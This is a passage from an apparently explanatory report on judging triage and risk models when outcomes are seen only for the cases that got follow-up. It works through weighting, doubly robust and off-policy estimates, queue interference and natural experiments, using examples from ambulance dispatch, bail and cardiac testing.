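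Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every type of case must have some chance of follow-up. If no younger low-ranked caller ever got follow-up, the weight would be one divided by zero. If one in a thousand did, a single emergency among those followed up would count as a thousand. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that selective labels often violate this condition, because outcomes are never observed for the cases that experts find easiest to dismiss. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail.

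De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in the missing outcomes with the experts' judgement. In data on referrals to a child maltreatment hotline, they recorded a child as not at risk if a model of the staff's decisions put the chance of investigation below 5%. They weighted the other cases as usual. This may be a reasonable way to train a model when the staff are good at their jobs. Using it to validate a triage system is close to circular, because it assumes that consistent low rankings are correct.

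### Two chances to get it right

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a second model that predicts need. The analyst first adds up the predicted need for all calls, whether or not they had follow-up. The analyst then works out how far the predictions were off in the followed-up calls, weights those errors, and adds them to the total. For each call, the estimate is

predicted need + D × (actual need − predicted need) / chance of follow-up

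where D is 1 if the call had follow-up and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the second model is poor and predicts a 4.25% chance of need for every low-ranked caller, the raw rate in the 800 known outcomes. Its predictions add up to 340 misses. Among the 500 older callers with a known outcome, it predicted 21.25 cases of need and there were 30. The error is +8.75, or +35 after multiplying by the weight of 4. Among the 300 younger callers, it predicted 12.75 cases and there were four. The error is −8.75, or −175 after multiplying by the weight of 20. The corrected total is 340 + 35 − 175 = 200 misses.

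Now suppose the predictions are right, 6% for older callers and 1.33% for younger ones, but the analyst wrongly gives everyone a weight of 10. The predictions add up to 200, and the errors are zero in both groups, so the wrong weight doesn't change the total. The estimate is therefore correct if either the weights or the predictions are. Alonzo reports simulations in which this held for the whole receiver operating characteristic curve, and recommends the method for that reason.

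Double robustness doesn't help if both models lack the same information. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed a doubly robust estimator for hospitals that want to evaluate a model before using it but have no outcomes of their own. In one experiment, they took intensive care records from several US hospitals, simulated the outcomes so that the truth was known, and made outcomes less likely to be observed for older patients. Of the estimators they tested, theirs had the least bias in hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones. But when they let an unrecorded factor affect both the outcome and whether it was observed, every estimator became more biased as the factor's effect grew stronger.

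Overlap can be partly checked, but the assumption that the recorded features explain who got follow-up cannot, because no check on the observed data can rule out the influence of an unrecorded factor. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* requires both conditions for a single-valued estimate and otherwise gives only a range.

### Which measures go wrong, and in which direction

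In the 10,000-call example, incomplete follow-up overstates the system's sensitivity, but in other settings it can make a model look worse than it is. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model that predicted each patient's risk exactly. They then hid some outcomes in different ways and measured the model's accuracy on the rest.

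| Which outcomes remained | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mostly hard cases, with risk near 50% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Mostly easy cases, with risk near 0% or 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| All without the disease, half of those with it | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| All with the disease, half of those without it | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

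In the third and fourth rows, selection depends on the patient's features. The model's predicted risks still match the observed rates, but its sensitivity and AUROC are wrong. In the last two rows, selection depends on the disease itself. Sensitivity and AUROC are right, but the positive predictive value is wrong and the model appears to overestimate or underestimate everyone's risk. An analyst therefore has to know why outcomes are missing before deciding which measures to trust. Weighting restored the true values in every row, but Corbin and colleagues had set the chances of selection themselves. In the last two rows those chances depend on the disease, so an analyst with real data could not estimate them without knowing which unobserved patients had it.

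A model can also affect which cases are followed up. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics to predict whether blood test results would be abnormal. The models were meant to trigger alerts telling doctors not to order tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the alerts, the easiest cases no longer produce results, leaving only the hard ones to test the model on. In simulations, the apparent AUROC was up to 20% below the true one, so a hospital might scrap a useful model.

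Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small share of alerts at random. If the software withholds 5% of them, the doctor orders those tests as usual, and each result gets a weight of 20. In the simulations, this recovered the true AUROC, though less precisely as the withheld share shrank. Doctors will ignore some alerts for unrecorded reasons, so Corbin and colleagues would discard the results of those tests and use only the results from alerts withheld at random.

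### Disease that a heart tracing cannot show

In the examples so far, incomplete follow-up distorts a model's score. It can also distort what the model learns, so badly that the model ranks cases without follow-up in reverse order. Schubert and colleagues give this explanation for the results of their heart tracing models, which predicted stents and bypasses well in catheterised patients but did worse than chance at predicting later cardiac events in untested patients.

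Some forms of acute coronary syndrome show clearly on an electrocardiogram (a heart tracing), while others may not, particularly unstable angina, in which the heart muscle is short of blood but has not yet suffered measurable damage. Doctors use symptoms and blood tests as well as the tracing to decide whom to catheterise, but the models had only the tracing.

Doctors catheterise few patients whose tracings look normal, and usually because something else is alarming, such as the kind of pain the patient describes. Those who are catheterised are therefore an unusually sick group, and many have the hidden form of the disease. Patients with alarming tracings get the test whatever their symptoms, so they are a more ordinary mixture. As a result, a model trained only on catheterised patients learns that a normal tracing is a bad sign. But most untested patients with normal tracings have no alarming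 symptoms, and for them a normal tracing is reassuring.

In symbols, let a be the chance of testing for patients who have the hidden disease and b the chance for patients who don't, among people with the same tracing. Then

odds of hidden disease among the tested = odds among everyone × a/b

odds among the untested = odds among everyone × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

Schubert and colleagues simulated this with a single number for how abnormal the tracing looks. Hidden disease was unrelated to the tracing, and 70% of all cases of disease were hidden. An extra clinical sign, absent from the model's input, was present in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Doctors tested 90% of patients with the sign. Without it, they tested between 5% and 90%, depending on the tracing. For the most normal tracings, a works out at 81.5% and b at 13.5%, so testing multiplies the odds of hidden disease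 by six. For the most abnormal ones, a and b are both 90%, and testing changes nothing. The settings imply these shares of patients with disease of either kind:

| Tracing | Everyone | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most normal | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested column perfectly would rank patients with normal tracings first, although among untested patients they have a quarter of the risk of the others. In the simulation, the model's AUROC among untested patients was 0.38. Schubert and colleagues calculated the main results from the known probabilities, without training a model on samples, so a shortage of data can't explain the reversal.

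They also varied how targeted the testing was and how much of the disease was hidden. As testing went from random to fully targeted, the AUROC began to fall sharply just under halfway and dropped below 0.5 at about 60% of the way. With fully targeted testing, it dropped below 0.5 once hidden disease made up 35–40% of cases. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease reversed the ranking on its own.

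### Why one set of weights failed and another worked

In simulated samples of 30,000 patients, Schubert and colleagues weighted each tested patient during training so that the tested group would resemble the untested one.

| Training method | AUROC among untested patients | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights based on the tracing alone | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights based on the true chance of testing | 0.638 | 0.183 |
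| No weights, trained only on visible disease | 0.638 | 0.214 |

Weights based on the tracing made no difference because they give every patient with the same tracing the same weight. If 75% of tested patients with a normal tracing have the disease, the weighted share is still 75%. The true chance of being tested also depends on the clinical sign. Among patients with the most normal tracings, those with the sign had a 90% chance of being tested and get a weight of 0.11, while those without it had a 5% chance and get a weight of 19. These weights bring the share with disease down from 75% to the 14% found among the untested.

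The same argument applies to evaluation. If an analyst evaluated the backwards model on tested patients and weighted them by their tracings, the model would still appear to work. Unrecorded factors in dispatch could easily mislead an evaluation in the same way. Doctors may also test some groups of patients less readily than others, which would distort comparisons between those groups.

Developers who don't know why doctors tested some patients and not others can use the method in the last row of the table. They train only on disease that the input can show, which requires records that distinguish the kinds of disease. The resulting model ranks patients as well as the model with true weights, but its probabilities are too low because it ignores disease the input can't show.

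### The same contrast in real patients

To try this on real data, Schubert and colleagues used a dataset of 18,909 patients from a hospital in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone angiography and had specific diagnoses. They trained a separate model for each diagnosis and applied these models to the untested emergency patients in the US hospital.

| Training target | AUROC for that diagnosis, Chongqing | AUROC for cardiac events within 30 days, untested US patients |
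|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic pattern on the tracing (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |

The models for heart attacks remained useful in untested patients. When Schubert and colleagues sorted those patients into tenths by the blocked-artery score, the rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth to 30.5% in the highest. With the unstable angina score, the rate fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. The model for any acute coronary syndrome was barely better than chance overall, with more events at both ends of its score. About 70% of the acute coronary syndromes in the Chongqing data were unstable angina, which the tracing may not show, yet most clinicians would regard any acute coronary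 syndrome as the natural target for a model meant to detect the condition.

Part of the unstable angina result may simply come from how the diagnoses were labelled. Each diagnosis apparently had its own yes-or-no label, so patients with heart attacks counted as negatives for unstable angina. A model trained on that label would give low scores to tracings with signs of a heart attack, and would rank patients with cardiac events below those without them even if doctors tested everyone. This explanation does not apply to the broad target, or to the three models trained on stents and bypasses in the US hospital.

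Comparing catheterised with untested patients also changes the outcome being measured. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this flaw differential verification, the use of different reference standards for different patients. Among catheterised US patients, the broad Chongqing model's AUROC was 0.687 for a stent or bypass but 0.573 for cardiac events, so most of the fall to 0.517 came from changing the outcome rather than the patients. Schubert and colleagues did not publish the same check for the three US models.

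They acknowledge that cardiac events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease. These events can have other causes and do not follow every missed case, so an AUROC below 0.5 doesn't prove that patients with higher scores had fewer missed coronary syndromes. Repeating the comparison with deaths and with events confirmed by a blood marker of heart damage gave broadly similar results, but both outcomes have the same weakness.

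## Can old records show what a new ranking would have done?

A model can rank cases accurately without improving what happens to them. Liu and colleagues mention an observational study in which an early warning system for school dropouts in Wisconsin had little or no effect on students' success. An ambulance service choosing a new prioritisation system therefore needs to ask whether patients would have fared better if that system had set the order.

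For each caller, let the potential outcome Y(fast) be 1 if they would come to serious harm with a fast response and 0 if not, and define Y(slow) the same way for a slow response. The harm rate under a ranking is the average of these outcomes over all callers, using Y(fast) for those it ranks high and Y(slow) for those it ranks low.

Suppose a new system in the 10,000-call example also ranks 2,000 calls high, but moves 300 callers up and 300 others down. Of the callers moving up, 30 came to harm after waiting. Of those moving down, six came to harm despite a fast response. If a fast response would have spared 20 of the 30, and a wait would have harmed another 15 of the callers moving down, the new system would prevent five cases of harm overall. The service can count the 30 and the six from its records, but not the 20 or the 15, because those depend on responses the callers did not receive.

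### Treatment that hides risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example of how such records can mislead. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. One system, which learned simple rules from past cases, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

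The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and could not tell what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake but let them correct it by changing one number. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the patients, and asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspect that early or aggressive care explains those patterns too.

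Testing on new cases from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because the asthmatic patients among them also went to intensive care. A model that treats asthma as protective will score better on such a test than one that correctly treats it as a danger. In dispatch, the equivalent would be a complaint that always gets a lights-and-sirens response and usually ends well.

### Predicting the outcome under one response

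Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose choosing one response in advance and predicting what would happen to everybody under it. They tested the idea on more than 30,000 calls to the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicting whether another referral would follow within six months if the call was not investigated. They trained a conventional model on all the calls and a counterfactual model only on calls that staff had screened out, then compared the two in three ways.

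| Outcomes used for the comparison | Which model looked better |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | Conventional |
| Recorded outcomes of screened-out calls only | Neither |
| Estimated outcomes of all calls if staff had investigated none | Counterfactual |

The recorded outcomes favour the conventional model because they include families whom an investigation had helped. If help kept a family from being referred again, a correct warning about that family looks like a false alarm. Using only the screened-out calls avoids this, but leaves out the families whom staff were most worried about. For the last comparison, Coston and colleagues used doubly robust estimation, the combination of weights and predictions that can also correct accuracy estimates for incomplete follow-up.

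They also simulated 100,000 cases in which treatment removed nine tenths of the risk. Without treatment, 40% would have had the bad outcome, but only 17% did. Scoring models against the recorded outcomes picked the wrong one, and the doubly robust estimates came closest to the truth.

Nobody knows the true risk behind each hotline call, so Coston and colleagues compared the models with what staff did later. They expected the children whom staff went on to place outside the home to have had the highest risk, but the conventional model gave the highest risks to the screened-out calls. If each model had flagged half of all calls, the conventional one would have caught just over half of the children later placed outside the home, and the counterfactual one 73%. This is good evidence against the conventional model but weaker evidence that the counterfactual model is right, because the inputs included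 call-takers' ratings of risk and danger, which may have influenced the later placements.

The method assumes no unrecorded factors, and it requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case sometimes got the fixed response. Coston and colleagues suggest dropping cases that staff were nearly certain to investigate, since nobody needs a risk score for them. That is reasonable when a score only advises staff on doubtful cases, but a new dispatch model would rank every call, including types of complaint for which callers have never had to wait.

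### Off-policy evaluation, worked on six calls

Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of one way of making decisions from data collected under another. In the direct method, as *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) explains, the analyst fits a model that predicts the outcome of each kind of case under each decision, and then averages the predictions for the decisions that the new system would make. The main alternative uses only real outcomes. It keeps the cases where the old and new decisions agree, and divides each outcome by the probability that the old system would make that decision:

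estimated harm rate = (1/n) × sum of (agree × harm / p)

Here n is the number of callers. "Agree" is 1 if the new system would give the caller the response they actually got, and 0 otherwise. "Harm" is 1 if the caller came to harm, and 0 otherwise. p is the old system's probability of giving that response to that kind of caller. The table applies the formula to six invented callers.

| Caller | Old response | p | New response | Harm | Weight (agree / p) |
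|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast | 0.8 | Fast | No | 1.25 |
| B | Fast | 0.5 | Slow | No | 0 |
| C | Slow | 0.5 | Slow | No | 2 |
| D | Slow | 0.8 | Slow | Yes | 1.25 |
| E | Slow | 0.8 | Fast | Yes | 0 |
| F | Fast | 0.5 | Fast | No | 2 |

Under the old system, two of the six callers (33%) came to harm. Only D adds to the total for the new system, so the estimate is 1.25/6, or 21%. D counts as 1.25 because eight in ten callers like D waited under the old system, and all of them would wait under the new one.

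E came to harm after waiting, and the new system would have sent a fast ambulance. The formula does not rely on the assumption that a fast ambulance would have helped. In a large dataset, a fifth of callers like E would actually have received a fast response, and each of them would count as five. The six calls here include no such caller, so the estimate of 21% means very little.

### Where the estimate breaks down

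If callers like D had waited only one time in ten under the old system, D's weight would be 10 and the estimated harm rate would be 10/6, or 167%, which is impossible. Dividing by the sum of the weights (15.25) instead of by six gives 66%, but the reliability of that figure depends almost entirely on one caller. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this version as biased, though it approaches the true rate as data accumulate.

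The method also discards callers like B and E, on whom the two systems disagree, so the more the new system differs from the old one, the fewer cases the method has left to weight. Kallus (2017) argues in *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning* that discarding these cases makes the estimates imprecise. Kallus instead proposes choosing all the weights together so that the weighted data match the new system's decisions as closely as possible. This approach can also use the discarded cases.

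Repeated decisions make these estimates less reliable because the weights multiply. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses this kind of estimate for intensive care, where it describes testing treatment policies directly on patients as infeasible. A dispatcher with a queue also decides repeatedly, each time a vehicle comes free. If the old dispatcher had an 80% chance of agreeing with the new system at each of ten decisions, each agreement would have a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. A caller for whom all ten agreed would then have a weight of 1.25 to the tenth power, or about 9.3.

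Strict protocols cause a different problem. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* that governments and health systems rarely build randomness into their rules, and that the weights are undefined without it. If a protocol ranks every back pain call low, the chance of a fast response to back pain is zero.

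An analyst may not notice that the old protocol never gave some kinds of caller a fast response. Suppose the new system would move up 200 back pain callers, none of whom got a fast response under the old protocol. The two systems disagree on all 200, so these callers add nothing to the weighted total of harms, which the analyst still divides by 10,000. The formula therefore treats them all as unharmed, and the new system could look safer simply because it changes decisions that the old protocol never varied. The analyst can check for this by adding up the weights, which should come to about 10,000 but here would fall 200 short on average.

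Services that give dispatchers more discretion have better overlap. But the variation in their decisions that makes the estimate possible may come from unrecorded factors, such as a caller's tone of voice, that also bias the estimate.

Staff may not follow the new ranking. Liu and colleagues mention a pilot in which software suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. An off-policy estimate that assumes full compliance may therefore not match what would happen in practice.

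### When one caller's ambulance is another caller's delay

All these methods score callers one at a time, which assumes that a service can speed up one response without slowing another. Coston and colleagues consider scoring cases separately reasonable for child protection, because investigating one family is unlikely to change what happens to another. The assumption is wrong for a busy ambulance service. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on how others are treated. *Operational Dosage* (2024) examines programmes with limited staff, where interference arises because people queue for the same service.

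If a fast response never hurts anybody, scoring callers separately will always favour ranking everyone high. Comparing rankings that use the same number of fast responses is fairer. Simulations in *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (2026) give some support for this. When the researchers fixed the average chance of treatment, a method that ignored interference did about as well as methods that allowed for it. When they instead set a target outcome, that method chose policies that missed it.

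The waiting times of other callers can change even when the number of fast responses stays the same. Suppose one ambulance comes free at 14:15, three callers are waiting, and each job takes an hour.

| Caller | Time of call | Wait in order of arrival | Wait if C goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14:00 | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| B | 14:05 | 70 minutes | 130 minutes |
| C | 14:10 | 125 minutes | 5 minutes |

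The total wait is 210 minutes either way. Moving C to the front shortens C's wait by two hours and lengthens A's and B's by an hour each. Whether that is an improvement depends on how an hour of waiting affects each of them.

Hospital records contain signs of the same trade-off. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) found that 126 critical patients spent an average of 5.8 hours in the department, while 590 patients at the next level of urgency spent an average of 8.0 hours. The researchers suggest that staff start tests on these patients but leave them whenever a critical patient arrives. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the times include treatment as well as waiting.

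### Simulating the queue

Analysts usually deal with interference by simulating the whole queue. An analyst takes the times of past calls from the dispatch log, estimates how long each journey and job would take, and, in the simulation, sends each free vehicle to whichever caller the new system ranks first. The analyst also runs the same calls through the old system to check whether the simulation reproduces callers' actual waits.

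Simulating a new ranking requires assumptions about behaviour. The simulation has to account for local habits, such as holding one ambulance back for the next priority 1 call, and for dispatchers who change the order when a waiting patient gets worse. Callers who wait longer under the new order may ring again, cancel or find their own way to hospital. Patients whom a crew reaches late may need more time at the scene, which would delay the next caller too.

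Errors in the log carry over into any simulation that uses it. In the emergency department study, the recorded time from arrival to triage was exactly one second for all 1,754 patients, evidently because of how the software stored it. A simulation based on that column would have no queue for triage.

Even a perfect simulation of the queue would produce only waiting times. Converting those times into deaths or other harm requires an estimate of how Y(slow) changes with the length of the wait for each kind of patient, which must come from outside the simulation.

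### Why longer waits can look safer

Comparing patients who waited with patients who did not gives misleading estimates of the effect of delay, because staff move the sickest through faster. In *The association between length of stay in the emergency department*, patients at the highest triage level who stayed longest had 37% lower odds of dying within seven days than those who stayed for the shortest time. At the two lowest levels, longer stays were associated with more deaths. The sickest of the most urgent patients probably leave quickly for intensive care, and some die soon after arriving, so the lower odds presumably do not mean that delay protects these patients.

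Adjusting for triage level is of limited help. *Emergency Department Triage, Transfer Times, and Hospital Mortality*, a Dutch study of patients admitted to intensive care, notes that patients at the same level can differ in severity, which can affect how long they wait.

Researchers look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to need changes who waits, without anyone deliberately randomising patients. Score cut-offs, chance shortages and differences between individual dispatchers can all provide one.

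### Patients on either side of a cut-off

Many systems turn a score into a decision at an arbitrary cutoff. A regression discontinuity design compares patients just above and just below it. These patients should be nearly identical, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the decision.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients just above and just below an alert cut-off at Stanford Hospital. A commercial model scored inpatients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score of 65 triggered an alert asking the patient's nurse and doctor to discuss the case using a checklist. About 950 of the 9,938 patients had a highest score within seven points of the cut-off. At the cut-off, the alert reduced the share who needed an emergency team, moved to intensive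 care or had a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

Several checks supported the design. Patients' ages and other illnesses did not jump at the cut-off score of 65, and scores did not bunch on one side of it. Outcomes also did not jump significantly on wards where staff received no alerts. But when Gallo and colleagues included patients more than nine points from the cut-off, the confidence interval for the effect included zero. They found no clear effect on deaths in hospital (a fall of 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6). Calling an emergency team and moving a patient to intensive care are also staff decisions, so the alert could change them without changing how ill the patient was.

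The result applies to the alert, discussion and checklist combined, and only to patients scoring around 65. Gallo and colleagues suggest that patients far above the cut-off may already be obviously ill, while those far below may have little to gain.

An ambulance service could compare callers just above and just below the boundary between two priority levels, provided that nurses could not adjust the recorded answers to push a caller over it. This would estimate how much a faster response helps borderline callers at current levels of demand. It would not show how much a faster response would help a caller with a heart attack whom the system had given a very low score. It could also exaggerate the benefit of moving the boundary, because callers just above it may be taking ambulances that callers just below would otherwise have had.

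### Chance shortages and other delays

Big marathons close roads, which can slow ambulances. A study of older patients in 11 US cities compared those admitted to hospital for a heart attack or cardiac arrest on race days with similar patients admitted on other days. TCTMD's *Running a Risk* reports that 28.2% of the race-day patients died within 30 days, compared with 24.9% of the others, and that morning ambulance journeys took 4.4 minutes longer. The longer journeys may not account for all the extra deaths. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that nearly a quarter of the patients came without an ambulance, and nobody recorded how long their journeys took. The study estimates the effect of the whole disruption on people with conditions that dispatchers already treat as urgent, so it provides little evidence about deprioritised callers.

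Hospital closures cause longer-lasting delays. The review *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* includes research on how closures affected heart attack deaths. Closures that added less than ten minutes to the journey led to a modest rise in deaths that faded after three years. When the journey grew by more than 30 minutes, the higher death rate persisted. Other studies in the review did not find a consistent link. Closures also send more patients to the remaining hospitals, so their effects include crowding as well as longer journeys.

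Evidence from unexpected crew shortages is more relevant to deciding who should wait. The University of York's *NHS patients more likely to die when ambulance crews off sick* (2026) describes a discussion paper by Sayli, Nicoletti and Moscelli, who linked staff records to more than 11 million ambulance journeys to English emergency departments between 2013 and 2018. They compared patients at the same hospitals whose ambulances came from stations with different levels of unexpected staff sickness. When sickness was higher than usual, deaths within 24 hours of arrival rose by 0.78%. Planned absences had no comparable effect, which makes it less likely that the result reflects general differences between stations. Older people, the most seriously ill and patients in busy winter periods were the most affected.

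The 0.78% is almost certainly a relative increase. If one patient in 100 normally died within a day, it would mean about eight more deaths per 100,000 patients. It is the average effect of being short-staffed, which may not come only from delay, since replacement crews may be less experienced or more tired. Crew quality can matter a good deal. In *The quality and efficiency of public and private firms*, Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022) found that private ambulances in Sweden responded faster than public ones, but their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years. The researchers suggest that the private firms had saved money on the quality of their staff.

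The English data also include only journeys to hospital, so they leave out callers who died before an ambulance arrived and those who never got one. If short-staffed stations left more patients with less serious conditions at home, the patients who reached hospital would be sicker on average, and their death rate would rise even if waiting had harmed nobody. A study that started from the emergency calls and traced every caller would avoid this problem, and could estimate the effect of a shortage separately for callers whom dispatchers ranked low.

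## Can differences between decision-makers replace an experiment?

Doctors differ in how readily they order a test, and judges in how readily they release a defendant. If cases are assigned to them at random, each sees a similar mix, so the extra cases that one person follows up can show what another missed. Economists call this a leniency design.

Suppose two clinicians in the same emergency department each see 1,000 patients, who go to whichever clinician is free. Clinician A tests 300 patients and finds 45 cases of a disease, and clinician B tests 200 and finds 40. A's extra 100 tests found five extra cases, a yield of 5%, far below the average yields of A (15%) and B (20%). B's records contain no sign of a missed case, but the comparison suggests that B missed at least five. With only 1,000 patients each, a gap of five could easily be luck, so real studies need many more patients.

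### Contraction, step by step

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a way to test a model with such differences, called contraction. It uses the bail setting, where courts learn the outcome only for released defendants. The steps, with invented numbers, are:

1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants. Suppose this judge saw 1,000 people, released 900 and jailed 100.
2. Choose a target release rate, such as 80%.
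3. Sort the 900 released defendants by the model's predicted risk.
4. Remove the riskiest until the target is reached. Here the model removes 100 people and leaves 800.
5. Count how many of the remaining 800 failed to return to court, and divide by all 1,000 defendants.

Failure rates here are shares of all 1,000 defendants, including those not released. If 54 of the 800 defendants the model would release failed to return, its failure rate is 5.4%. If a stricter judge released 800 of 1,000 similar defendants and 72 failed to return, the judge's failure rate is 7.2%, so the model did better at the same release rate.

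The model only removes people from the group the lenient judge released, so every outcome in the calculation is on record. The analyst never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, even though the judge may have noticed things about the defendants that are absent from the data.

The 5.4% reflects the judge's decisions as well as the model's, because the judge chose the first 100 people jailed. If the model alone would have released some of those 100, nobody knows how they would have behaved. The method also can't evaluate release rates above the lenient judge's own, here 90%, and it relies on one person's caseload, which may be small.

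For triage, the analyst must do the reverse, starting with the clinician who tests the most and using the model to drop the tests of the patients with the lowest predicted risk. If the model drops 100 of A's 300 tests and the remaining 200 include 43 of the 45 cases, it has found three more cases than B did with the same number of tests. Because A and B saw similar patients, the model also misses three fewer cases than B.

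Contraction still can't give a miss rate for triage, because some missed cases may be among the 700 patients whom A never tested. An analyst could therefore learn that the model misses fewer cases than B without learning how many either misses. This problem doesn't arise in bail, where the failure that matters is a missed court date, which only released defendants can have.

### Bail in New York

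Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 bail decisions in New York City. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. They then compared judges who worked in the same courts at similar times, sorted them into five groups by leniency, and applied contraction to the most lenient group.

The extra defendants jailed by the stricter judges came from all levels of predicted risk, rather than only from the next-riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The 56.3% is an observed outcome, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about the people in jail.

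The study's best-known numbers come from a simulation in which the model re-ranks all defendants. Failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or judges could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. These figures depend on stronger assumptions than contraction does, because the model would release some people whom the judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved, mainly from similar defendants whom judges had released.

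Rambachan's later analysis of the New York decisions is more cautious. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, it found that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation. Roughly, this means that accurate beliefs about risk and a stable trade-off between the harm of jailing someone and the harm of a missed court date could not together explain their decisions.

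### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) examined 246,265 emergency visits to a large urban hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after about 3% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients got a stent or bypass. A model trained on the tested patients could separate useful tests from wasteful ones, as 1% of tests in the lowest tenth of predicted risk led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Yet doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group.

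That could mean that doctors had overlooked these patients or that they knew something the model did not. The model's predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among untested high-risk patients, ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. They then measured the effect of an unrecorded factor more directly than most studies do, by adding heart tracings, which doctors had seen but the model had not. The predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients with tracings.

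They therefore looked at what happened to untested patients. In the highest-risk band, 15.6% had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days, far above the 2% at which clinical guidelines call for considering a test. Some of these patients may have been too frail for treatment. But doctors order a heart tracing at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble, even for frail patients, and the rate was still 4.3% among high-risk patients who had no tracing.

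Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a leniency design, which relies on the fact that triage staff change from shift to shift and some shifts lead to more testing than others. They compared patients who arrived at the same hour, day of the week and time of year, and calculated the testing rate for each patient's shift from the other patients on it. A high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of a test in the highest-testing tenth of shifts and a 16.8% chance in the lowest.

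Patients seen on high-testing shifts were no healthier on average over the following year, but the high-risk patients among them had fewer heart attacks, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths. The researchers counted diagnosed events only after the first 30 days, because tested patients are in hospital, where staff notice more problems. Data on deaths came from Social Security records, which do not depend on whether a patient was tested.

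The estimated benefit is very large. If all patients in the riskiest fifth had arrived on the highest-testing quarter of shifts, their one-year death rate would have fallen by 2.5 percentage points from 7.7%. The chance of a test ranged from 5.8% in the lowest-testing quarter to 32.3% in the highest, so this would add at most 26.5 tests per 100 patients and save at least one life for every 11 extra tests. Even in the riskiest tenth, only 55% of tests led to treatment, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume from clinical trials that prompt treatment cuts deaths by about a quarter. On those figures, saving that many lives would require about two thirds of the patients treated because of the extra tests to have died within a year without treatment. The trials compared early with delayed testing, so the benefit over no test may be greater. Still, chance or some other difference between shifts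 probably accounts for part of the estimate.

### Chance assignment, and other ways staff matter

A leniency design fails if sicker patients tend to reach particular staff. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that patients on high- and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and heart risk factors, with only a tiny difference in predicted risk. They also checked for unrecorded differences. If high-testing shifts had received sicker patients, tests on those shifts should have found more disease than the model predicted. They found no clear sign of this, although the estimates were imprecise.

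Staff must also affect the outcome only through the decision. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (Kiani, Barton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from child protection where this is false. States more willing to leave children at home may also run programmes that make homes safer. Children there would do better than similar children elsewhere, and an analyst would wrongly attribute this to the decision to leave them at home.

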